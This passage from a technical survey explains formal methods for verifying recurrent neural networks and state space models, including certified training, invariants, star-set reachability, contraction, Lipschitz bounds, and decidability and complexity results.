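Lengthening the sequence from four steps to seven lowers Prover's share from 91% to 63%, while going from 32 units to 128 raises it slightly. Going from one layer to three lowers the share at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ from 89% to 65% when Prover uses single planes, but raises it from 91% to 95% when it uses weighted planes. Ryou and colleagues suspect that the share rises because the additional layers give the optimisation more weights to adjust.

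On the same search over the first of seven steps, Prover took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 with weighted ones, while POPQORN took 2,160. Prover also certified larger changes at every step. In Ko and colleagues' own tests, POPQORN took about four hours on 16 graphics processors for 1,000 images read in four steps each, and a day for 14 steps.

DeepPrism's advantage is large with single planes but mostly disappears with weighted ones, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. How the rectangle is divided then matters more. On a two-layer network with four steps and $\varepsilon=0.02$, dividing it into four triangles certified 20% of the images, four rectangles 54%, and sixteen rectangles 64%. On a one-layer network, each division certified 23%.

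Some figures in Lin and colleagues' paper look like copying errors. The times for nine and sixteen rectangles on the two-layer network match the times for four rectangles on two other networks, to a hundredth of a second at all six radii. The results for RNN-Guard, another verifier, are 51%, 39%, 27%, 11% and 0% on both spoken digits and film reviews. These repetitions don't affect the table above, but they make the timings of finer divisions and the comparison with RNN-Guard less reliable.

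Prover can also handle larger networks. Ryou and colleagues applied it to an LSTM with four layers of 256 units that recognises a person's activity from motion sensors. On a classifier that recognises 35 spoken words, Prover certified 75% of the correctly classified recordings against changes 110 decibels below the peak and 46% against changes 100 decibels below it.

### Training a network that is easy to certify

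A verifier may fail to prove that a network is robust because the network isn't robust or because the bounds are too wide. Certified training addresses both problems by including the bounds in the training objective. For an LSTM that classifies text, the developers first list the permitted substitutes for each word. If each word in a 71-word review has five substitutes, the review has $6^{71}$ versions, or about $10^{55}$, which is too many to train on.

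Instead, a program encloses the vectors for each word and its substitutes in a box. Suppose that "good" has the vector (1.0, 0.2), "great" has (1.4, 0.1) and "fine" has (0.7, 0.5). The smallest box around them runs from 0.7 to 1.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. It also contains vectors that belong to no permitted word, such as (1.4, 0.5). The program carries the boxes through the LSTM as intervals and computes a lower bound on the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the other's. Training then minimises

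$$\kappa\,\ell(m) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\underline m),$$

where $m$ is the margin on the original text, $\underline m$ is the lower bound over all substitutions, $\ell$ is the usual loss and $\kappa$ sets the balance. For $m = 2$ and $\underline m=-1$, the loss $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ is 0.13 on the original text and 1.31 at the lower bound. Most of the pressure is therefore on the worst case. If $\underline m$ is positive after training, no combination of listed substitutes can change the answer.

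Intervals are imprecise, but they are quick enough to compute at every training step. If tighter bounds took 1.5 seconds per review, 50 passes through 2,000 reviews would take about 42 hours for the bounds alone. Training can also compensate for the imprecision. A network that rotates its state, as in the earlier example, gets very wide intervals and therefore a large loss, so training moves it towards weights that give narrower intervals.

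This pressure can limit what an LSTM remembers. Suppose each word adds 0.1 to the width of the interval for one memory coordinate. With the forget gate at 1, the width reaches 7.1 after 71 words, but with the gate at 0.9 it never exceeds 1. Certified training therefore favours networks that forget, which may reduce their accuracy on texts where an early word matters. The choice of substitutes matters too, because if the list treats "fine" and "great" as interchangeable, the network has to ignore a difference that could help it classify a review.

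The certificate covers only the listed substitutions, so it doesn't apply if a word is deleted or a "not" is added. Papernot and colleagues' attack could substitute any word in the dictionary. A useful classifier shouldn't give the same output under all such substitutions, because enough of them can turn a positive review into a negative one.

### What a small distance leaves out

A common objection to these certificates is that real inputs rarely differ by a small amount in every number. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 is less than three of the 255 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can change a pixel at its edge by nearly 1, about a hundred times as much. A radius large enough to cover this shift would allow almost any image to turn into any other. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a survey of verification methods,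 Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) note that a very small radius may not reflect real robustness, and that a different answer may be reasonable when the radius is very large.

Some of the changes certified in the speech results are too small for a 16-bit audio file to store. Prover certified 46% of spoken words as robust to changes 100 decibels below the peak, which is one part in 100,000 of the loudest sample. A 16-bit file stores amplitude in steps of one part in 32,768 of the maximum, so even for a recording that uses the full range, the permitted change is about a third of one step. At 80 decibels below the peak, where the spoken-digit results are better, the limit is still only about three steps.

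Distances between word vectors have a similar problem. DeepPrism certified 84% of film reviews for changes of up to 0.05 in each coordinate of the word vectors. Another word falls inside this region only if its vector is within 0.05 of the original in every coordinate, and even close synonyms probably aren't. A box built around a list of substitute words, as in certified training, contains actual alternative texts.

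The objection is weaker when the region matches a known source of error. If a thermometer is accurate to within 0.1 degrees, robustness with a radius of 0.1 means its measurement error cannot change the answer. Linear bounds can also describe changes that affect many numbers together. Suppose two sound samples both have the value 1, and their coefficients in the lower bound on the margin are 3 and −3. If each sample can change independently by up to 0.1, the bound can fall by 0.6. If only the volume changes, both samples scale by the same factor and their effects on the bound cancel. A verifier that treats volume as the only uncertain quantity could therefore certify a much larger change.

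Differences in timing are harder to include. When a speaker says a word more slowly, the recording has more frames, but the bounds above apply only to a fixed number of steps. For short words, one can certify each plausible length separately, but longer or open-ended inputs need a proof that does not depend on the number of steps.

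## Proving properties over long or unlimited sequences

A recurrent network that controls a machine may run for hours, and its developers cannot know in advance how many steps it will take. To prove properties over such long sequences, researchers have tried to reduce the computation needed for each step, or to replace the step-by-step calculation with an argument about one step that applies to all of them.

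### One copy of the network for each step

The most direct approach is unrolling. For a five-step sequence, a program makes five copies of the network and passes the hidden state from each copy to the next. The result is a feedforward network, which has no loop and takes the whole sequence as a single input. It gives the same output as the recurrent network on every five-step sequence, so a verifier for feedforward networks can check it.

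In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) used unrolling to verify recurrent controllers, which they call agents. At each step, the agent observes its environment and chooses an action. The action changes the environment, which determines the next observation. A specification might require a cart to be within a certain distance of its starting point after five steps.

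Their program turns the agent, the environment and the opposite of the specification into a mixed integer linear program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU unit $h = \max(0, v)$, with $v$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, fits this format with one extra variable $\delta$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$h \ge 0,\qquad h \ge v,\qquad h \le u\,\delta,\qquad h \le v - l\,(1-\delta).$$

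With $\delta = 1$ these constraints force $h = v$, and with $\delta = 0$ they force $h = 0$. If a solver finds values that satisfy the whole list, they describe a run that violates the specification. If no such values exist, the specification holds. The method is therefore sound and complete for the chosen number of steps. But in the worst case the solver has to try both values of $\delta$ for every unit at every step, which gives $2^{128}$ combinations for 16 units over eight steps.

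Akintunde and colleagues tested a network with 16 hidden units that balances a pendulum by pushing it left or right with a fixed force. They asked whether the pendulum, starting upright or leaning slightly to the right, could lean more than a given angle to the left after $n$ steps. For three steps and an angle of 2.6 degrees, their verification program found a failure in which the pendulum started upright and at rest, and the network kept pushing it in the same direction until it passed the limit. Because a pendulum's motion is nonlinear, the program approximated it with a ReLU network, and the results apply to that approximation.

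An unrolled network receives all the observations at once, so the early copies have to carry the later observations until they are needed. One version of the program multiplies each observation by the input weights at the start and carries the 16 resulting numbers. The other carries the raw observation, which is much shorter. The units that carry these numbers must not apply ReLU, which would turn negative values into 0, but the printed definition omits this exception. The table gives the problem sizes, and the solving times for an angle of 18 degrees.

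| Steps | Variables, weighted inputs carried | Variables, raw inputs carried | Time, weighted inputs | Time, raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 | 0.06 s | 0.004 s |
| 2 | 736 | 620 | 0.05 s | 0.06 s |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |
| 6 | 5,788 | 3,008 | 74 s | 14 s |
| 7 | 8,171 | 3,915 | 54 s | 32 s |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 | 693 s | 0.7 s |

Carrying raw inputs was faster in every test of four or more steps. The times are irregular, probably because a solver can stop as soon as it finds a violation but must rule out every case to prove there is none.

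The number of variables grows with the cube of the number of steps. The agent's fifth action depends on all five observations, and the program adds a new unrolled network for each action instead of reusing the previous network's hidden state. If the pattern continued, 100 steps would require about 2.3 million variables even with raw inputs. With a single chain of copies, the number of variables would grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but the solving time could still grow exponentially.

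### A condition that every step preserves

An invariant is a condition that holds for the initial state and still holds after any step from a state that satisfies it. It therefore holds after any number of steps. The hand proof in the first section used an invariant to show that the state of the one-number network always stays between 0 and 1.

An invariant is easy to use but hard to find. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, limit the search to one form, in which each coordinate of the hidden state lies between two straight lines through zero:

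$$\alpha_l\, t \;\le\; h_t \;\le\; \alpha_u\, t.$$

Their example is a network with one neuron, $h_t = \max(0,\, h_{t-1} + x_t)$, which starts at $h_0 = 0$ and outputs its state. Every input lies between −3 and 3, and the aim is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The program uses binary search to find an $\alpha$ for which every step preserves the upper bound $h_t \le \alpha t$ and the bound is low enough to prove the property. Starting with the range from 0 to 8, the search proceeds as follows.

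| $\alpha$ | Does every step preserve $h_t \le \alpha t$? | Bound after five steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes, since $4(t-1)+3 \le 4t$ | 20 | Too weak, so $\alpha$ must fall |
| 2 | No, since $h_1$ can be 3 | None | Too strong, so $\alpha$ must rise |
| 3 | Yes, since $3(t-1)+3 = 3t$ | 15 | Property proved |

In a larger network, these conditions cannot be checked by hand, so the program builds what Jacoby and colleagues call a snapshot network, a single copy of the network that takes the old hidden state and the time $t$ as ordinary inputs. Marabou, a verifier for feedforward networks, then searches for an old state within the bounds and an allowed input that lead to a new state outside the bounds. If there are none, the bounds are an invariant. Marabou next searches for a state within the invariant, at any time up to the maximum length, that can produce a forbidden output. If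 it finds none, the property holds. If it finds one, the result is unknown, because the network may never reach that state.

The maximum length appears only as an upper limit on $t$, so the snapshot network is the same size for 180 steps as for five. On a small network at 180 steps, this method took 2.5 seconds. Akintunde and colleagues' program had not finished after 24 hours, so this method was at least 34,000 times faster in that case.

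Several units in one layer complicate the search, because each unit's bound depends on the others. Suppose the first unit computes $\max(0,\, h^1_{t-1} + h^2_{t-1} - x_t)$, with inputs between −3 and 3. If the second unit is always 0, every step preserves the bound $h^1_t \le 8t$. If the second unit's bound is loosened to $2t$, the first unit can reach $8(t-1) + 2(t-1) + 3 = 10t - 7$, which breaks its own bound from the fourth step onwards. Jacoby and colleagues say that this happens within three steps, but $10t - 7$ is still below $8t$ at the third step. To avoid the problem, they use another mixed integer program to choose all the bounds in a layer together. That program must include every time step, but it covers only one layer, and it was never the slowest part of their experiments.

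They tested the method on six networks trained to distinguish 20 speakers. Each had one or two recurrent layers of two to eight units, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 units. For 25 random inputs and every length from 2 to 20 steps, the verifier had to prove that changing each input number by up to 0.01 could not raise the second-ranked speaker above the first. It proved 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67%), with a median time of 5.4 seconds, and left the rest unresolved. Each input was a random list of 40 numbers that stayed the same at every step, so the results measure how well the verifier works and provide little evidence about speaker recognition.

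The program proved fewer cases at longer lengths, because its bounds keep growing with $t$ even when the state does not. Suppose the one-neuron network halves its previous state before adding the input, so that $h_t = \max(0,\, 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t)$. Its state never exceeds 6, because $0.5 \times 6 + 3 = 6$. But the first state can be 3, so the lowest line through zero that bounds the state is $3t$, which gives a bound of 60 after 20 steps. The constant bound of 6 is also an invariant and holds for sequences of every length.

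### Following the set of reachable states

A verifier can also compute the set of reachable states step by step, without guessing a bound. Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, represent this set with star sets. A star set contains every point of the form

$$c + a_1 v_1 + \dots + a_m v_m,$$

where $c$ and the vectors $v_i$ are fixed, and the numbers $a_i$ can take any values that satisfy a list of linear constraints. Multiplying the set by a weight matrix changes only $c$ and the $v_i$. Adding a new input appends that input's vectors and constraints. The star therefore records how the state depends on every earlier input, which separate intervals cannot do.

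ReLU splits a star in two when a unit's range crosses zero, and the exact version of the method keeps both parts. In Jacoby and colleagues' one-neuron network, the first input can be written as $3a$ with $a$ between −1 and 1. After the first step, one star contains the states $3a$ for $a \ge 0$, and the other contains only the state 0. The next input can push values in either star below zero, so both split again. Every star splits at every step, so after 20 steps there are $2^{20}$ stars, or about a million.

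In practice, the number of stars usually grows more slowly. On the small speaker-recognition network, the exact method needed one star at 20 steps for ten of the 25 inputs. For the hardest input, the number of stars rose from 3 at five steps to 4,181 at 20 steps, and the calculation took 378 seconds. On average, the method took about a tenth as long at 20 steps as Akintunde and colleagues' program. Both methods are sound and complete for a fixed length. When a star reaches a forbidden output, its constraints describe all the input sequences in that star that cause the violation.

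The relaxed version prevents the growth by enclosing each ReLU whose input range crosses zero between linear bounds, much as Lin and Hong's method does. It uses the same upper line but replaces their parallel lower line with the two conditions $y \ge 0$ and $y \ge v$, where $v$ is the unit's input and $y$ its output. The allowed values then form a triangle. Each such unit adds one variable and three constraints, and the result is still a single star. The triangle is smallest when the range of $v$ is exact, but computing the exact range requires solving two optimisation problems per unit, so the user can replace some or all of the exact ranges with quick estimates. The table compares the methods at 20 steps, with 25 inputs for each network.

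| Units in the recurrent layers | Invariants | Relaxed stars, exact ranges | Relaxed stars, estimated ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 proved, 5.0 s | 23 proved, 0.08 s | 23 proved, 0.05 s |
| 2 and 2 | 25 proved, 8.3 s | 9 proved, 92 s | 6 proved, 0.28 s |
| 4 | 12 proved, 151 s | 25 proved, 0.13 s | 24 proved, 0.05 s |
| 4 and 2 | 15 proved, 14 s | 18 proved, 14 s | 15 proved, 0.33 s |
| 4 and 4 | 8 proved, 2.6 s | 21 proved, 509 s | 12 proved, 0.43 s |
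| 8 | 2 proved, 14 s | 17 proved, 11 s | 9 proved, 0.07 s |

The relaxed method's speed advantage over invariants depends on the network and the sequence length. Tran and colleagues describe the method as 100 to 5,000 times faster, which is true in many settings. With exact ranges, however, relaxed stars were nearly 200 times slower than invariants at 20 steps on the network with two layers of four units. With estimated ranges, they were always faster at 20 steps, by a factor of 6 to 2,800.

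The relaxed stars' advantage over the invariant method is also probably larger than Tran and colleagues claim. On the four larger networks, they report 1,241 proofs for the invariant method and 1,672 for relaxed stars, which is 35% more. But the entries for the invariant method in their full table add up to 968, which would make the improvement about 72%. The 968 figure is probably right, because it brings the invariant method's total for all six networks to 1,918, almost exactly the number that Jacoby and colleagues reported.

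A disagreement about the small network is more serious. Jacoby and colleagues reported that both their program and Akintunde and colleagues' program proved it robust for all 25 inputs at every length tested. Tran and colleagues' exact method found violations for 12 of the 25 inputs at 20 steps. The two teams tested slightly different properties, because Jacoby and colleagues checked only whether the second-ranked speaker could win, while Tran and colleagues allowed any other speaker to win. But Tran and colleagues also report that Jacoby and colleagues' invariant program still declared every input robust when they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, which suggests a fault in the program. A proof that a method is sound does not rule out mistakes in its implementation. Tran and colleagues do not say whether they ran the network on their violating inputs, a simple check that would show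 whether the speaker really changes.

### Invariants without a length limit

Star sets and the growing bounds of Jacoby and colleagues both need a maximum sequence length. A fixed set of states $P$ removes this limit if every allowed input takes every state in $P$ to a state in $P$. If $P$ also contains no state with a forbidden output, a network that starts in $P$ is safe for as long as its inputs stay within the allowed range.

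In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, Zhang, Shinn and colleagues looked for such sets in a network trained on a neuroscience task in which people or animals watch dots moving in noisy directions and report whether they move mainly left or right. The network has seven recurrent units and runs for 110 steps: ten of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 for the response. One specification requires the network to choose the matching direction if the evidence stays within a given positive range throughout.

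The program represents the reachable states as polytopes, shapes with flat faces. It computes where one step can lead from a polytope, and if part of the result lies outside the polytope, it pushes the faces outwards to enclose that part. It repeats this until a step no longer leads outside or the polytope includes an unsafe state. If it does include one, the program advances by one exact step and tries again from there.

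This search may never finish, even for a simple network. Suppose $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$, with inputs between 0 and 3. Starting from 0, the upper end of the set grows to 3, 4.5, then 5.25, approaching 6 but never reaching it. Guessing a larger range avoids the endless search. The range from 0 to 7 is an invariant, because the next state is at most $0.5 \times 7 + 3 = 6.5$. But if 6.8 is an unsafe state, this range can't prove safety because it contains 6.8, even though the network never reaches that state.

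With a limit of 100 minutes per case, the invariant search settled 27 of 30 ranges of evidence, and the exact form of an earlier star-set program settled 19. The invariant search failed on the other three ranges because its polytopes grew to about 100,000 faces within 15 steps, while the exact star-set program settled each of them in about half a second. On a harder specification, in which one step of evidence points the wrong way, the exact star-set program settled 29 of 48 cases and the invariant search settled 23. Neither method is always better, so running both would have settled more cases than either alone.

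The invariants apply only while the input range stays the same. The network receives a different signal in the response phase, so Zhang and colleagues had to find separate invariants for the evidence and response phases. For a network in daily use, someone would have to justify the assumed input range, because a single input outside it can move the state out of the invariant.

### Contraction

Some networks have a property that limits the effect of disturbances at every length without a search for a set of states. Suppose that for any two states $h$ and $h'$ and any input $x$,

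$$\lVert g(h,x) - g(h',x)\rVert \le k\,\lVert h-h'\rVert, \qquad k<1.$$

Each step then shrinks the difference between two states to at most $k$ times its size. This property is called contraction. Suppose also that changing the input by some amount moves the new state by at most that amount, and that a disturbance of size $e$ affects the input at every step. If $d_t$ is the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed states, then $d_t \le k\,d_{t-1} + e$. Starting from $d_0 = 0$, this gives

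$$d_t \le e\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{t-1}) \le \frac{e}{1-k}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $t$. In the one-number network $h_t = \tanh(x_t + 0.5h_{t-1})$, tanh never increases a difference, so $k$ is 0.5 and the state moves by at most $2e$. Without disturbances, the final state is at most 0.46 if the last input is 0 and at least 0.76 if it is 1, and the threshold is 0.5. A disturbance of up to 0.018 in each input therefore cannot change the network's answer, which proves local robustness around all strings of 0s and 1s of any length at once.

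An Elman network with tanh or ReLU is contracting if the spectral norm of its recurrent matrix $W^h$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, is below 1. Developers can enforce this in training. But contraction makes the effect of every input fade, whether the input is useful information or a disturbance.

| $k$ | Largest effect of a disturbance $e$ at every step | Trace of an input after 50 steps | After 1,000 steps |
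|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2e$ | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 0.9 | $10e$ | 0.5% | Practically zero |
| 0.99 | $100e$ | 61% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | $1{,}000e$ | 95% | 37% |

The traces are upper limits, which the linear update $h_t = k\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ reaches. With $k = 0.9$, two sequences that differ by 1 in an input 50 steps ago produce states only 0.005 apart. A disturbance of about 0.00026 at every step can make these states indistinguishable by moving each one by 0.0026. Stability in this sense protects the network from recent noise by discarding old information, whether or not the task still requires it.

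### Whether useful networks can be stable

Researchers disagree about how much the restriction to stable networks matters. Miller and Hardt argued in *Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) that it often matters little. They found that stable networks performed about as well as unconstrained ones on many standard tasks. They also proved that a feedforward network with a limited window of recent inputs can approximate a stable recurrent network, so the stable networks may have done well because the tasks required little long-term memory.

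Some tasks rule out contraction over the whole state space. To compute parity, a network must keep the states for odd and even counts of 1s apart, however many 0s it reads. In a contracting network, those 0s bring the two states together until the output can no longer separate them by any fixed margin. Recognizing email addresses causes the same problem. The strings a@bb...b.com and aabb...b.com differ only in their second character, but only the first is an address. In a contracting network, their final states get closer as the number of letters after that character grows.

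But a network can resist noise without losing all information about earlier inputs. Take $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, and suppose that ordinary inputs lie between −0.3 and 0.3. If the state is at least 0.8, the next state is at least $\tanh(1.3) \approx 0.86$, so the state stays above 0.8 as long as the inputs are ordinary. By symmetry, a state below −0.8 stays below −0.8. An input of −4 moves any state to $\tanh(-2) \approx -0.96$ or lower, and an input of 4 moves any state to about 0.96 or higher. The sign of the state therefore records which of these two strong inputs came last, however many ordinary inputs follow.

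This network is not a contraction, since it can nearly double a small difference between states near 0. But within each of the two invariant ranges, every ordinary step reduces differences by almost half. Contraction within separate regions gives both stability and memory, as long as the task needs only a limited number of memories. A proof requires invariants showing that the state stays within its region on ordinary steps, and the strong signals must always be large enough to move the state between regions.

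Gates complicate the argument further, because they can preserve a memory for a long time without letting in much noise. This may be how the Mamba-2 model described earlier retrieved a number from 256,000 tokens of filler. Preserving even 1% of the trace over that distance with a constant $k$ would require a $k$ of about 0.99998, and the disturbance bound $e/(1-k)$ would then be roughly $56{,}000e$. In Mamba, each decay factor is below 1, so the difference between two states shrinks when both receive the same tokens. But the factors can be arbitrarily close to 1, and changing a token also changes how much of the old state survives, so the bound doesn't apply directly.

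The case for contraction is stronger when the network models a physical system in which the effects of past inputs also fade. In a water tank with an open outlet, the effect of yesterday's inflow gradually disappears, so a stable network can model the tank without discarding much that matters. A language model, however, may need a name from the first page of a document when it reaches the last, and a rate of decay that suits the tank would erase that name.

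### Certified Lipschitz bounds

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, studied this kind of physical system, with networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks. They bound a network's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its inputs:

$$\lVert \Delta y_N \rVert \le L\,\lVert (\Delta x_1,\dots,\Delta x_N,\Delta h_0) \rVert.$$

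Here $\Delta y_N$ is the change in the output at step $N$. The right-hand side includes the initial state $h_0$ because many industrial controllers restart their model from a new measurement every few seconds, and any error in the initial state then affects the prediction.

Their method unrolls the network for $N$ steps, but doesn't split any units. The slope of tanh always lies between 0 and 1, so if the input of a tanh unit changes by $\Delta v$ and its output by $\Delta h$, then

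$$\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0.$$

The program multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight and adds them together. It chooses the weights to find the smallest $L$ for which the sum implies the Lipschitz bound. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that has efficient solvers. Each sequence length requires a separate calculation, because the bound covers only the output at the final step.

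Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained 100 networks with a penalty on spectral norms above 1, continuing until each network's norm was below 1. To judge how tight their bounds were, they used gradients to search for the most damaging changes. For sequences of length 1, the certified bound was on average less than 1% above the largest factor the search found. The gap widened with length and settled at about 30% for long sequences of up to 100 steps. The true constant lies between the certified bound and the largest factor found.

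Random sampling gave much more optimistic estimates of the constant. Even 10 million random pairs of inputs missed the most damaging changes, and the underestimate grew with sequence length. Limiting the inputs to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the certified bound by only 1.1% on average, probably because the networks are most sensitive within that range.

Even when a Lipschitz constant levels off with length, the bound it gives for constant noise can keep growing. The norm on the right-hand side combines all the steps, so a disturbance of size $e$ at each of $N$ steps has a total size of $e\sqrt{N}$. For the update $h_t = 0.9h_{t-1} + x_t$, the constant levels off at about 2.3, which gives a bound of about $23e$ after 100 steps and $230e$ after 10,000. The contraction argument gives $10e$ at every length. The Lipschitz bound is more useful when the total disturbance is limited, as with a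 single faulty reading.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer point out that an unstable network has no Lipschitz bound that holds for every length. Such a network can still be reliable. The two-state network above, for example, can magnify a tiny difference near 0 without limit as the number of steps grows, but it handles noise safely once its state is in one of the two invariant ranges. A Lipschitz constant for the whole state space has to account for the unstable region near 0, even if the network never operates there.

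When a recurrent network controls something, a proof that covers unlimited running time has to treat the hidden state and the environment's state as one system. A network that is stable alone can become unstable when its outputs affect its later inputs. Suppose a controller with the update $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$ acts on an environment that returns $0.8h_{t-1}$ as the next input. The controller is a contraction with $k = 0.5$, but in the loop its state follows $h_t = 1.3h_{t-1}$ and grows without limit. If the environment returned $0.3h_{t-1}$ instead, the factor would be 0.8 and the loop would be stable. Akintunde and colleagues' unrolling treats the network and environment as one system for a fixed number of steps.

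## What cannot be decided, and how far current verifiers reach

No verifier can answer every question about recurrent networks that calculate with unlimited precision. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved in the early 1990s that such networks can carry out any computation that a computer program can, and no algorithm can answer every question about programs.

Siegelmann and Sontag's networks have fractions as weights. In place of tanh they use a function that returns 0 for negative numbers, 1 for numbers above 1, and the number itself in between. A single coordinate $q$ of the hidden state can store a list of bits of any length. To add a bit $b$, the network replaces $q$ with

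$$\frac{q}{4} + \frac{2b+1}{4}.$$

Starting from 0, storing a 1 changes the number to 0.75, and then storing a 0 changes it to 0.4375. If the number is at least 0.75, the latest bit is a 1, and if it is between 0.25 and 0.5, the latest bit is a 0. The network can remove that bit by multiplying the number by 4 and subtracting 1 for a 0 or 3 for a 1. Two numbers like this can store everything to the left and right of a Turing machine's current position on its tape, and a Turing machine can run any program.

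For any program, we can build a network that runs a little more of the program each time it reads a letter and accepts once the program has stopped. This network accepts some string if and only if the program eventually stops. An algorithm that could determine whether any given network accepts at least one string could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

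### Checking the record of a computation

State space models update their state linearly, so this construction doesn't carry over directly. Alsmann and Lange found another one for the same question of whether a model accepts at least one input, which they call satisfiability. Their model reads a record of a program's run and checks that every step is valid, rather than running the program itself.

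The record comes from a Minsky machine, which has a finite list of states and two counters. In each state, the machine either adds 1 to a counter, or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts 1 if it isn't. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it reaches its final state.

Suppose a machine adds 1 to its first counter twice, moving from the start to state P and then to Q. In Q it subtracts 1 repeatedly until the counter is zero, and then moves to its final state. Each letter of the record gives an action and the next state. The record below leaves out one subtraction.

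| Letter | Previous state | Counter after the step | Faults so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1, go to P | Start | 1 | 0 |
| Add 1, go to Q | P | 2 | 0 |
| Subtract 1, stay in Q | Q | 1 | 0 |
| Counter is zero, go to the final state | Q | 1 | 1 |

The last letter marks the counter as zero, but the counter is 1, so the model rejects the record. If the missing subtraction is restored, the model accepts the record.

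The model needs three layers. The first keeps the counters by adding 1, −1 or 0 at each step. The second recalls the machine's previous state. It has one coordinate for each state of the machine, with the update $h_t = \tfrac14 h_{t-1} + x_t$, where $x_t$ is 1 if the machine is now in that state and 0 otherwise. The result reveals both the current bit and the previous one:

| Current bit | Previous bit | Range of $h_t$ |
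|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 to 1/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 13/12 |
| 1 | 1 | 5/4 to 4/3 |

These ranges don't overlap, so a small feedforward network can read off the previous state. It then checks whether the program allows the step and whether the counters fit the action. The third layer adds up the faults. The model accepts if the record has no faults and ends in the final state, so it accepts some input if and only if the machine reaches that state. All three layers multiply their old state by fixed factors of 0, 1/4 or 1. The result therefore holds even for the older state space models, which use the same matrix at every step.

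Satisfiability stays undecidable even if the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. A counter can't exceed the number of steps, so 10 bits are enough for a record of a thousand steps and 20 for a million.

A program that tries every string in order of length will eventually find one that the model accepts, if there is one. If there is none, the program runs forever, and no other method can recognise every such case. So a long enough search can in principle find any error, but no method can always confirm that there are none.

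### The cost of the decidable cases

The question becomes decidable if either the input's length or the number of bits has a fixed limit. Computer scientists describe the cost of such problems with complexity classes, which measure time or memory against the size of the problem's description:

- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time limited by a fixed power of the problem's size.
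- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, but allows exponential time for the check.
- EXPSPACE is like PSPACE, but allows an exponential amount of memory.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. A problem's difficulty also depends on how its length limit is written, because the work is measured relative to the size of the problem's description. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks in unary but only ten digits in binary, so the same amount of work counts as harder when the limit is in binary.

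| Restriction | Same matrix at every step | Diagonal matrix that may depend on the token, as in Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Length limit in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit in binary | NP-hard, in NEXPTIME | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |
| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete (from 6 bits) |
| Number of bits in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |
| Number of bits in binary | NP-hard, in EXPSPACE | PSPACE-hard, in EXPSPACE |

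When the length limit is written in unary, the problem is in NP because a computer can check a proposed input by running the model on it. It is NP-hard because a model can encode puzzles such as choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The input lists the chosen numbers, the hidden state adds them up, and the model accepts if the total is right and no number appears twice. With 100 numbers there are $2^{100}$ possible selections, and no known method is fast in every case.

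A model with a fixed number of bits has finitely many hidden states, at most $2^{Ldb}$ if it has $L$ layers with $d$ coordinates of $b$ bits each. In a longer sequence, some state must occur twice, and removing the tokens between the two occurrences doesn't change the answer. A search therefore needs to consider only sequences up to a known maximum length, which Alsmann and Lange set at $2^{2Ldb}$. The search can build these sequences one token at a time, storing only the current state and the number of steps.

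To prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard for diagonal models, Alsmann and Lange encode formulas about time, such as "the alarm sounds until someone resets it". Their model reads the sequence backwards. Let $a_t$ be 1 if the alarm sounds at a given moment and $b_t$ be 1 if someone resets it. The "until" statement is true if there is a reset now, or if the alarm sounds now and the statement is true at the next moment:

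$$h_t = a_t\,h_{t-1} + b_t.$$

Alsmann and Lange state that six bits are enough for this, but $h_t$ grows by 1 at every step where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are both 1. Multiplying the old state by $a_t(1-b_t)$ instead keeps $h_t$ at 0 or 1 and repairs the proof. In both versions, the factor that multiplies the old state depends on the input. It is an open question whether models that use the same matrix at every step are easier to analyse.

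### Why finite precision helps little

Every real computer uses a limited number of bits, so in practice whether a network accepts any input is decidable. But a recurrent network with 50 units of 32 bits each has up to $2^{1600}$ hidden states, or about $4\times10^{481}$. If tanh keeps each unit between −1 and 1, about $2^{1550}$ remain. A computer that had checked a billion states a second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4\times10^{26}$.

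The PSPACE result limits the memory a verifier needs, but not the time. A standard method for searching a graph with little memory would need about a megabyte for these $2^{1600}$ states, but it would take far too long to finish. The shortest input that reveals an error could also be too long to store.

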